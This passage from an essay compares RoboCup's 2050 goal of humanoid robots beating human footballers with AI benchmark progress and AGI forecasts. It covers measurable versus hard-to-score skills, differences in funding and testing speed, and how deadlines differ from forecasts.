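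The scores of late 2026 seem to fit this argument, with 94% on FrontierMath, where a computer can check the answers, and 49% on FrontierCode 2.0, which also grades design and judgement. But this is weak evidence, because Cognition made its test hard on purpose and the two tests' difficulty levels are unrelated. A better test would follow both kinds of task on one scale for several years. ARC-AGI-3 is another reason for caution. In the spring of 2026, when the best models scored under 1% on its games, its designers wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach. Five months later one model had almost a full score. Games have clear wins, so this doesn't refute Kapoor and his co-authors, but it does show how quickly a skill can cross the chasm once somebody finds a way to score it.

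Robot football has both kinds of task. Walking and kicking, which a simulator can score, improved suddenly. Nobody has agreed on how to measure whether a robot can challenge a human player safely, and that skill has hardly begun to develop.

The dates people give for AGI also depend on how the question is worded, so a date means little without its resolution criteria. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. The two questions describe almost the same state of the world, but the answers are 69 years apart. The RoboCup members who predicted the first "full game" against humans had a similar problem because nobody had told them what a full game was.

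### Where the comparison breaks down

Money is the largest difference between RoboCup and AI development. Most RoboCup teams are university groups with small budgets, and even the investment that their supplier Booster announced in 2025 was a tiny fraction of the revenue that Todd counted for two AI companies. RoboCup may miss a target because nobody could afford to reach it, so a miss is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. AI companies can pay to overcome many such obstacles, which makes their failures more informative. Nobody would spend millions to train for RoboCup's Small Division, but AI companies can pay for practice on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, so their successes may be less informative.

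Software is also much quicker to test than hardware. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra through its games for about $19,000 and could repeat the run at any time. The 2026 ARC contest drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, according to Faisal, while the Humanoid Soccer League had 56 entries and one tournament. When a company improves a model, every customer can use the new version the same day. A better robot has to be manufactured, and its owners have to charge, repair and transport it. Training in simulation has narrowed this gap, but it doesn't help with skills that simulators represent badly, such as handling a tackle from a person trying to win.

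For this reason, a slow decade in robot football is weak evidence that AI progress will be slow. Nor does a jump on a mathematics benchmark give much reason to expect robots to catch up soon. Progress in one field is the strongest evidence about the other where both use the same method, as they do with reinforcement learning in simulation.

Finally, 2050 is a deadline that RoboCup's founders chose, while most dates for AGI are forecasts. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance by a certain year, others can score that forecast for accuracy alongside many similar ones. If the robots lose in 2050, no forecast will have failed, because the founders never said how likely a win was. A deadline is useful if it gets people to work on the right things, even if they miss it.

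Some AI dates are deadlines, like RoboCup's 2050 goal. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Readers often take such a date for a prediction, and it may also be one, since the person announcing it knows the company's plans. But it also helps attract staff and investors, who would be less excited by a cautious estimate. Unless OpenAI publishes its criteria first, it will also decide what counts as an automated researcher, whereas RoboCup's goal will be tested against an opponent trying to win.
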